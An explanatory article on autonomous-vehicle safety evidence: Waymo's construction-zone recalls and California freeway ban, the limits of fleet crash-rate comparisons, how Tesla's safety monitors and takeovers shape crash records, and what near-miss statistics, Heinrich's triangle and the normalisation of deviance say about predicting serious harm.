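The second reason resembles the school bus fault. In both, the software put a sensible aim, such as letting a bus through or keeping away from a hazard, ahead of a rule that should have come first. Such a fault is hard to find by testing one aim at a time, because it appears only when two of them conflict.

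Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. When it first reported the recall to NHTSA on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended report of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority, and slows the car if it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a zone anyway. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

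Waymo didn't have to learn all of this from experience. The Phoenix closures were planned, so the people responsible for the roadworks knew the places and times in advance. With an accurate list, Waymo would have known which ramps to avoid without any car first driving past the signs. Lists go out of date, though, and crews sometimes close a lane without notice, so the cars also need to recognise cones.

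The problem recurred after the correction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites later recall documents showing that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that none of the incidents caused a collision or injury.

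The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 by driving across the lanes ahead of it. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it.

| Known incidents | What Waymo or the state did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Six in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed how it handled planned closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
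| Seven in the Bay Area, 18 May | Waymo paused freeway driving, then installed new software | Eleven closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
| The eleven incidents and the police traffic break | California banned driverless freeway driving, and Waymo stopped it nationally | Waymo filed another recall |

If there were no incidents in the 14 weeks between 25 June and the start of October, someone reviewing the June remedy in late September would have had good reason to think it had worked.

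Waymo stopped freeway driving in May the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes, but in October and early November it was still running freeway service after eight incidents over five weeks. Stopping after the first of those eight would have prevented further incursions by its driverless cars. Scattered incidents may not look like a pattern until someone puts them together, which could explain the delay, but the people working in those lanes were still at risk.

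### Taking the cars off the freeway

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways there starting 11 November. It considered them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones after the earlier corrections. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. As of early December, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted the ban.

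Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere else too. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt to freeway rides in California was the second there that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

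An automated vehicle's operating domain is the set of roads, places, speeds and conditions in which it may drive. Unlike a software fix, removing freeways from the domain works before anyone understands the fault, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Passengers lose time on slower roads, but they can still get a ride.

Waymo used the same approach for floods. In May 2026 it recalled about 3,800 cars because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it had tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

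However, a car that stays off the freeway provides no new evidence about how it would behave there. Waymo therefore plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban allows this because it applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The specialist can take over before the car reaches the cones, so Waymo can deliberately approach the boundary with much less danger to the people working behind it.

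At the end of November, Waymo announced two more recalls on the same day, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, running either the fifth or the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth. For now, the remedy for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers reports that one of the two recalls still had no final fix.

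Waymo stopped using freeways but refused a request to stop driving in Austin during the hours when children travel to and from school. The Austin request was more disruptive than the freeway closure in one respect, because it would have stopped the whole service in the city for more than eight hours every school day, including the busiest times, and passengers could not have taken a slower route instead. A narrower restriction, such as avoiding the streets on each bus's route while it is collecting children, would have disrupted the service less. But Waymo would have needed up-to-date routes from the school district, and a late bus could still have met a Waymo car.

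### How the crash record works

Waymo often answers concerns about individual incidents with its overall crash record. It has reported that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The comparison is between the robotaxis' actual crashes and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. If human drivers had 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 54 over 271 million miles. A 95% reduction would leave about three.

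A robotaxi fleet's crash rate must be compared with the human rate for similar driving. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, since they have no junctions or pedestrians. If a company compared its crash rate on streets and freeways combined with the human rate on streets alone, its cars would look safer than they are. Suppose people have 0.2 crashes per million miles on streets and 0.05 on freeways. A fleet that drives as well as people do and splits its miles equally between the two would have 0.125 crashes per million miles. It would appear to have 38% fewer crashes than people if it were compared with the human rate on streets.

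The record also provides limited evidence about freeways. Waymo opened them to the public only in November 2025, in a minority of its areas, and halted or restricted freeway driving in April, May and June. Most of the 271 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, so a problem on freeways would have little effect on the total, even if the benchmark handles freeways correctly. The record also ends in June, before the eleven incidents in the autumn.

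A second difficulty is that human drivers do not report every crash, especially minor ones, whereas a robotaxi company has recordings and a legal duty to report. Missing human crashes would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, so the figure for serious crashes is one of the more dependable parts of such a comparison, but it is based on few events. If the cars had three serious crashes, as in the example, one or two more would change the percentage noticeably, though the reduction would still be large. Waymo also did the calculation itself.

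### What a good average leaves unanswered

Waymo's cars did not hit anyone in the documented school bus violations, so neither the 24 in Austin nor the six in Atlanta worsened its crash record. An injury record can include the child whom a Waymo car struck near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a separate case that NHTSA is investigating, but it can't include near misses.

About 30 violations without a reported collision are also weak evidence that passing a bus is harmless. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 10% per violation. Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the cars' sensors can detect a child in the road, so the true figure is probably much lower. But waiting for more violations to find out would put children at risk.

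The record is more relevant to deciding whether to stop the service. If Waymo had suspended its taxis during school hours, many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. If the 95% figure is right and applies to those trips, more people would have been seriously injured in ordinary crashes. Some of the human drivers would also have passed school buses, as five other cars did on East Oltorf Street. This is a serious argument against the district's request, and a better one than the fact that no child has been hurt.

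It is still incomplete, because the 95% is an average over all hours and streets, while the district was concerned with a small number of encounters in which a mistake could kill a child. Waymo itself did not treat the average as sufficient in the freeway case, since it stopped the service even though its cars had caused no reported injuries. When Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, announced the school bus recall, he said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but conceded that the company also had to recognise when its cars should behave better.

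An average also doesn't show how a fleet's mistakes cluster. When one person misreads a lane closure, the next driver will usually read it correctly. But Waymo's cars all run nearly the same software, so if one enters a closed lane, others that arrive in similar conditions are likely to do the same. Five did so on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Seven cars in one night are much more dangerous for a road crew than one car on each of seven nights in different cities, although the average would be the same.

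The shared software helps once engineers have found the right correction. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But if the correction is incomplete, every car still has the remaining fault. That would affect more cars as the fleet grows, and it grew from an estimated 2,000 cars in October 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026.

To judge a recurring failure, people need to know how often it happens when it could happen. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 2,000 miles, to take an invented figure, then one citation for every 1.2 million miles, which sounds negligible, is one for every 600 stopped buses. A city with several hundred school buses, each making many stops a day, might reasonably find that rate unacceptable, even if the same cars were the safest on its roads. Human drivers should be judged by the same measure,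 since they may illegally pass more than one stopped bus in 600.

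## Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis and what takeovers reveal

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, every car carried an employee who could stop it. Unlike Waymo's crash record, which covers cars with nobody at the wheel, Tesla's early record reflects the combined performance of the software and the employee, so it can't be used to determine how much of the safety came from the employee.

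### From a monitor in every car to no steering wheel

The employee, known as a safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat of a Model Y, according to TechSpot. Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and later expanded the driverless service to other cities. By August, volunteers and public records had identified 143 driverless cars in Austin, 25 in Houston, 22 in Dallas and six in Florida, as Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*. About 657 more Teslas were carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California still requires a human driver.

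On 3 September, Tesla started commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla also runs supervised Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals, in Austin and elsewhere. Tesla's engineering chief said in October that the company aimed to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

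Tesla has removed human supervision in stages, a little like a SafeOpt search. But a crash-free week with a monitor could mean either that the software had plenty of safety margin or that the monitor kept stepping in, so it does not measure that margin.

### Crashes and miles

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not the distance the vehicles have driven. Calculating Tesla's crash rates from these official counts therefore requires mileage from other sources.

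| Tesla's robotaxis | Reported crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July to November 2025, with monitors | 9 | 500,000 | 55,000 |
| Austin, up to early 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |
| Driverless cars, up to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 |

The news site Electrek took the 500,000-mile figure from a chart in Tesla's financial results (*Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*). The 800,000-mile figure is also an outside estimate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, is the source of the driverless figures and puts the distance at "nearly 2 million miles".

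Alvarez found only two crash reports for Tesla's driverless cars in June, and in both another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. The increase from three to nine is unlikely to be chance, but a larger fleet could explain part of it. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage.

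By mid-November NHTSA had also recorded eight Cybercab crashes, four of them in driverless cars (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Most were minor, such as hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour. Another 5-mile-per-hour crash, in Austin, involved hospital treatment, and in Florida a Cybercab and a passenger car collided at 53 miles per hour.

### Why comparisons with human drivers are disputed

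Electrek compared Tesla's one crash per 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed nine times as often. Adding an estimate of unreported human crashes raised the human rate to one per 200,000 miles, which reduces the ratio to about 3.6.

Both ratios depend on what counts as a crash. Tesla's 17 incidents in Austin up to March 2026 happened at an average of 5.9 miles per hour, and Alvarez notes that many were the other driver's fault. Many human drivers would not have called the police about such a collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles on public roads from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report.

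If the same 22% share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles. That is about twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. However, the 22% comes from other companies, mostly from a time when they also had to report trivial contacts, so it is probably too low for Tesla. Three crashes are also too few for a reliable rate.

Leaving out every crash that another driver caused would create the opposite bias, because the human rate includes those crashes. The roads also differ, since the human rate is a national average that includes freeways, whereas Tesla's cars started in one city.

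Human supervision is another difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that automated systems and people have, and includes only driverless crashes for the automated systems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers. This is reassuring about supervised cars, but it doesn't show how the software would do alone.

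### The crashes a monitor prevents

If a monitor prevents a certain share of the crashes that the software would otherwise have, the rate for the software alone is

unaided crash rate = observed crash rate ÷ (1 − share prevented)

Nobody outside Tesla knows that share. The effect on the early record of 14 crashes in 800,000 miles could be small or very large:

| Share of crashes that monitors prevented | Miles per crash without monitors |
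|---|---|
| None | 57,000 |
| 30% | 40,000 |
| 62% | 22,000 |
| 90% | 5,700 |

The formula assumes that the monitors never cause a crash themselves and that their presence does not change where the cars drive.

Tesla's driverless cars went about 83,000 miles per crash, more than its cars with monitors. If the monitors prevented no crashes, the software improved about 1.5-fold by this measure, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few crashes. If they prevented 62% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the software improved almost fourfold. Tesla may also have removed the monitors first on the easiest routes, which would explain some of the apparent improvement.

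The number of takeovers would help narrow this range, but Tesla doesn't publish it. Crash reports are a poor substitute because a successful takeover prevents the crash and so never appears in them. This is why, as Loynds mentions, every takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision.

Motorhead found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue on its own, and the employee was trying to get it moving again. The crashes show that a takeover can add risk as well as remove it. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two reports, only the written description showed that a person was driving, so an analyst who relied on the form's other fields would have blamed the software for a human error.

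### Simulating what would have happened

An operator that keeps a recording of each takeover can estimate how many crashes its monitors prevented. Waymo published such an estimate in 2020, when it still did most of its driving with trained operators behind the wheel. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all from 2019 and including 65,000 driverless miles. They simulated the next few seconds after each takeover as if it had not happened:

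1. They gave the software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They used the version that had been driving the car, since a later one might already have learned from the event.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
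4. If the two still made contact, they estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The third step matters because other road users had reacted to the operator's driving. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps driving, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. A simulation in which the robotaxi slows but the driver behind follows the recorded path would show a rear-end crash that a real driver would probably have avoided.

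| Expected severity | Contacts that happened | Simulated contacts | Share simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 | 53% |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 | 63% |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 62% |

The claim that Waymo's operators prevented 62% of crashes is based on this total and is slightly too high. In two of the 29 simulated cases, the car did make contact, but less severely than in the simulation. One of the 18 other contacts involved a driverless car, so nobody could have taken over. If the two cases are counted as not prevented and the driverless one is excluded, the operators prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. "Crashes" is also a strong word for some of these contacts, because Schwall and colleagues counted every touch, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

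The operators prevented some kinds of contact more often than others. Of the 17 contacts that could have caused an injury, 13 (76%) occurred only in simulation, including the most severe one, in which an oncoming car turned left across the robotaxi's path. A record of monitored driving can therefore omit a larger share of dangerous crashes than of trivial ones, although 17 contacts are too few to measure the difference well.

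The real and simulated contacts differed even more in type. Fourteen of the 18 real contacts were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Crossing or turning vehicles accounted for 14 simulated contacts but only one real one. Similarly, if Tesla's monitors usually stop the car before it hits something, its early crashes will mostly be other people hitting a slow or stationary car, even if the software needs frequent help. The monitors did not prevent all other crashes, though, and the first nine also included collisions with a cyclist, an animal and two fixed objects.

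### Where the simulation can go wrong

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations can't establish exactly what would have happened. Some of the simulated contacts might never have occurred, and some takeovers that looked unnecessary might have prevented a crash, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. Their model gives each person a single fixed reaction, but real reaction times vary, so they suggest calculating a probability of contact instead.

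The errors may not cancel out, because the researchers used the model of human reactions only when the first check found an overlap. The model could therefore rule out a suspected collision but could not find one that the first check had missed. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. If the simulation was wrong about one in 1,000 of the apparently harmless ones, the operators prevented about twice as many contacts as the simulation found.

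It also leaves out any second collision. This probably has little effect on the totals, because a more severe second collision is rare in police-reported crashes on similar roads.

Outsiders can't easily check the result, because both the driving software and the model of human behaviour belong to Waymo. The company compares its simulations with real driving on a test track. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of hard braking, where a simulation is useful only if the simulated car brakes as the real one does. These tests provide more evidence for the model of the car than for the model of a surprised human driver.

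Even a perfect estimate of the share of crashes that Waymo's operators prevented would not apply to Tesla's monitors. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. They sat behind the wheel and could steer, brake or accelerate. Tesla's monitors sat in the passenger seat, where they could stop the car but could not easily steer it out of danger. They may have prevented fewer crashes than Waymo's operators, or more if Tesla's software led the car into danger more often.

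The simulation is more reliable for improving the software than for comparing companies. Waymo adds each takeover to a library of scenarios and tests later versions of its software on them, so it can find the same fault in a future release without another close call on the road.

### What companies have to disclose

NHTSA has required reports of automated-vehicle crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current rules took effect on 16 June 2025, just before Tesla's service opened. They cover any crash in which the automated system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the property damage was large enough.

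The reporting rules are lighter than they were. According to NHTSA's 2026 notice, companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and report the others monthly. The agency also added a threshold for property damage, which makes the data easier to compare with crashes involving human drivers. Companies no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, so when a company files nothing, readers can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objected that the changes did little about underreporting. NHTSA has since asked for approval to continue the programme for another three years.

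Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised both Tesla and the reporting rules in a letter to NHTSA of 16 June 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published. Their complaints about Tesla concern its claims for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in customers' cars, which Tesla's executives have called up to ten times safer than a human driver:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category.
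- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was active within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA uses 30.
- It relied on data that the cars send automatically, which may never arrive if a severe crash destroys the transmitter.

Under the five-second rule, if a driver notices a problem, takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of its statistic, although the software may have created the danger. A company's safety record can therefore omit failed takeovers as well as successful ones.

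The senators also objected that Tesla routinely withheld the details of its crashes as confidential. By August, Alvarez could describe both of the June crashes in detail, so Tesla's reports had become at least partly readable. The letter asked NHTSA, not Tesla, for answers by 6 July, and Tesla is not known to have replied publicly to the letter's criticisms.

Like Waymo's crash record, the federal crash reports leave out cases where a car crosses a safety limit but harms nobody. On 9 October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The file contained no crashes and four reports, three of which were links to social media videos. The crash-reporting rules would not have required Tesla to disclose such speeding.

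Markey and Blumenthal want companies to report traffic violations, sudden stops and incidents with school buses, as well as mileage, fleet size and road type. Their list does not mention takeovers, so even if NHTSA adopted all of it, nobody outside a company could work out how many crashes its monitors had prevented. NHTSA also plans a rule on how to assess automated driving, including measures that would predict safety, according to the regulatory agenda of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

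California has published counts of takeovers, or "disengagements," for companies that test automated cars there. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo had 21 in 628,839 miles in 2020, or about one every 30,000 miles. In Phoenix a year earlier, Waymo's operators took over more than once every 210 miles. These rates are hard to compare because the roads, dates and definitions differ. The Phoenix count, from Schwall and colleagues, includes every time an operator switched off automated driving, for any reason, while California counts only certain takeovers related to safety. A company can also lower its count by testing on easier roads or by telling its operators to wait longer before they step in, though waiting longer makes the testing more dangerous.

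## Whether near-misses predict harm

Correcting a machine after near-misses lets an operator learn from frequent, harmless events instead of waiting for someone to get hurt, but only if near-misses and serious accidents are related. If they aren't, the operator may spend years reducing near-misses while the risk of a death stays the same. The best evidence for a relation comes from road safety. Workplace studies give reasons to doubt it, and experiments suggest that people often draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss even when it is a real warning.

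### Time-to-collision

Crashes at any one place are usually too rare for engineers to judge quickly whether a redesign has made it safer. Suppose they redesign a junction that has one crash a year, and the true rate halves. Over three years they would expect 1.5 crashes instead of three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Near-misses are much more common, so engineers can detect a change in their rate sooner.

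Researchers can count near-misses using time-to-collision, which is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. On a straight road, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 5, the gap shrinks by 10 metres per second and the time-to-collision is 2 seconds. It rises again when the driver behind brakes, so researchers use the lowest value in each encounter. They commonly treat 1.5 seconds or less as critical.

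Vehicle paths cross and curve at junctions, so the gap used on a straight road is not enough to calculate time-to-collision. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) draw a line from each corner of a vehicle's outline in the vehicle's direction of motion relative to the other vehicle. If a line meets the other vehicle's outline, the time-to-collision is the distance along that line divided by the relative speed. If no line does, it is infinite.

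Time-to-collision does not capture every danger. If one car follows another one metre behind at the same speed, their time-to-collision is infinite, although the rear car will hit the front one if the latter brakes hard. The measure also leaves out severity, since 2 seconds from a collision counts the same at walking pace as at motorway speed.

### From close calls to expected crashes

In 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events at the far end of a distribution, to predict crashes from close calls. The method uses the pattern among the closest calls to estimate how often one would end in a collision. They chose it because of problems with the simplest method, which is to find the number of close calls per crash and assume that this ratio holds everywhere. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that such ratios are hard to keep stable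 and give little insight into how crashes happen.

A common version works like this:

1. Record the lowest time-to-collision in each encounter.
2. Keep only the encounters below a threshold, such as 1 second.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to how far these encounters went below the threshold. Its scale, σ, describes how far they typically went, and its shape, ξ, how quickly the more extreme ones become rare.
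4. Extend the curve to a time-to-collision of zero, which is a crash. If the threshold is *c* seconds, the chance that an encounter below it ends in a crash is (1 + ξ × *c*/σ) to the power −1/ξ.
5. Multiply that chance by the number of such encounters in a year.

*NsBM-GAT* (2025) also describes an alternative, block maxima, which takes the most dangerous encounter in each period of time.

Suppose the threshold is 1 second, σ is 0.25 and ξ is −0.2. The chance of a crash is then 0.2 to the power 5, or about 1 in 3,100. A junction with 5,000 of these encounters a year should have about 1.6 crashes.

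The estimate is fragile because it extends a curve beyond the data. The same junction should have about 11 crashes a year if ξ is −0.15 and none if ξ is −0.25. A few hundred close calls are too few to distinguish such values reliably.

### A comparison with real crashes

Liu and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with police records for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated the close calls with software trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. For each junction, they simulated one hour of weekday morning traffic five times, made a prediction from each run and averaged the five predictions. The police records covered crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

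| Junction | Predicted crashes per year | Actual crashes per year | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 1 | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 |
| B | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 |
| D | 4.25 | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 |
| E | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 |

All five predictions fall within the plausible range, and the method correctly identifies D as the most dangerous junction. But the ranges are wide, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years. Predicting 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have put all five predictions within the range, with only a slightly larger average error. When Liu and colleagues pooled the five runs before fitting the curve, three of the five predictions fell within the range.

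The calculation also treats all 8,760 hours of the year as if they were the morning peak, which makes the predictions too high. The published formula omits the number of close calls in each hour, which would make the predictions too low. The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that anyone can estimate a crash rate from near-misses.

Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes in the simulation itself. This gave 47,304 crashes a year for junction D, 1,752 for C and none for the other three. They think the software's data included plenty of human near-misses but hardly any crashes, so the software could reproduce only the near-misses realistically.

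Automated cars can collect real near-misses over a much larger area, because their sensors record everyone around them. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's cars. According to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used such data in 2025 to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In 2026 they added near-misses between vehicles and roadside structures. The review warns that counting encounters below a threshold identifies near-misses but does not show how likely a crash is.

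All these methods assume that a crash is a more extreme version of a close call. That is plausible for a driver who usually brakes late and one day brakes too late, but less so for a car whose software usually brakes in time and occasionally fails to detect a cyclist. The car's many well-judged stops would be almost no help in predicting such a collision, which has a different cause.

### Heinrich's triangle

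People in workplace safety have argued about the same assumption for much longer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, a 1931 book based on insurance claims and factory records, H. W. Heinrich estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so a company that halves its minor accidents should also halve its serious ones.

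Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, rejects both the ratio and the conclusion. Nobody has found Heinrich's original data, and the description of the 330 accidents changed between editions without explanation. They were first described as having the same cause, then only as being of the same kind, and later as also involving the same person. The last edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases. If the ratio held, more than 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents without injury, which companies at the time rarely recorded.

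The ratio also can't apply to every hazard. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. According to the triangle, the worker has a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt. Heinrich's term "major" is also misleading, because he used it for any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and most of those were not severe.

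Insurance figures show that serious accidents do not necessarily fall as fast as minor ones. American workers' compensation claims became less frequent between 1999 and 2003, but the percentage drop in claims above $50,000 was only about a fifth of the drop in claims below $2,000.

Manuele argues that serious injuries often come from rare combinations of causes. In one example, managers decline to replace an old gas alarm, cut the maintenance staff by a third and tolerate workers who skip the gas test. Then the alarm fails and someone dies. Statistics on cuts and sprains would not have revealed this danger, though a record of gas leaks and alarm faults might have. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents involving a powerful source of energy, such as moving vehicles or electricity, may predict severe ones.

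The same applies to robotaxis. Most of the contacts in Waymo's early Phoenix record were bumps from behind, and counting them would have been a poor way to learn about the danger from oncoming cars turning left.

Other evidence supports Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) followed more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years and found that those with a higher number of minor incidents were more likely to have a death. The link was weaker for less severe incidents, consistent with the triangle, although the triangle's shape depended on how the researchers grouped incidents by severity.

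This is compatible with most of Manuele's criticism. A badly run workplace may have more accidents of every kind, so minor incidents can help an inspector decide where to look. But handing out gloves to prevent cuts won't necessarily prevent a fatal fall. A fleet operator can likewise investigate when hard braking increases, but making the cars brake more smoothly may not prevent deaths.

### Treating a near-miss as a success

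A near-miss can be a good warning and still make people less careful. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near-miss or failure. The participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure. Only luck separated the near-miss from the failure, so the ratings largely reflected luck.

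In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw the same data on past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only some participants an extra paragraph about near-misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This suggests that telling a confident manager the correct probability may not be enough to make them more cautious.

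In an invented example, debris strikes a spacecraft on three flights out of ten, and one strike in five hits a vital part, so the risk of losing the craft is 6% per flight. The programme still has a better than even chance of completing ten flights without a loss. A manager who records only ten successes ignores the three strikes, which were the only evidence of the danger.

Experience with risk does not seem to protect people from this mistake. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes flood and hurricane studies by the same researchers, in which both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near-miss. Kirshner's *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, which means giving too much weight to the case at hand and too little to how often such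 events happen.

The effect depends on what people notice about the event. Writing on PreventionWeb, the researchers distinguish "resilient" near-misses, which make a system seem robust, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it seem fragile. People can often interpret the same event either way. When a storm turns away at the last minute, they see no damage, but when it flattens the garage next door, they see what could have happened.

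Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested this with a hurricane threat. People who read about an earlier, harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who read nothing about an earlier event. A near-miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless near-miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

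An operator can make a near-miss more useful by recording how close the harm was. "The car passed a school bus without a collision" sounds like a success, but the same event is much harder to dismiss when it is recorded as "The car passed 1.1 seconds before it would have hit a student."

Managers also influence what their staff notice. Design World reports that in a study of NASA co-authored by Peter Madsen, people recognised more near-misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and stressed the project's importance. Recognising a near-miss is only the first step towards correcting its cause.

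### How organisations get used to close calls

Sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept a fault they would once have found alarming. Her *System Effects* traces this process through the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. For years before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and for years before Columbia, pieces of foam had struck the shuttle during launch. Everyone at NASA knew about both problems, but a damaged flight was often followed by one with less damage, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. They dismissed some unusual incidents as unlikely to recur, and once damage became routine, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened this belief. Challenger was lost after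 24 launches without a failure, a record that by the rule of three is compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight.

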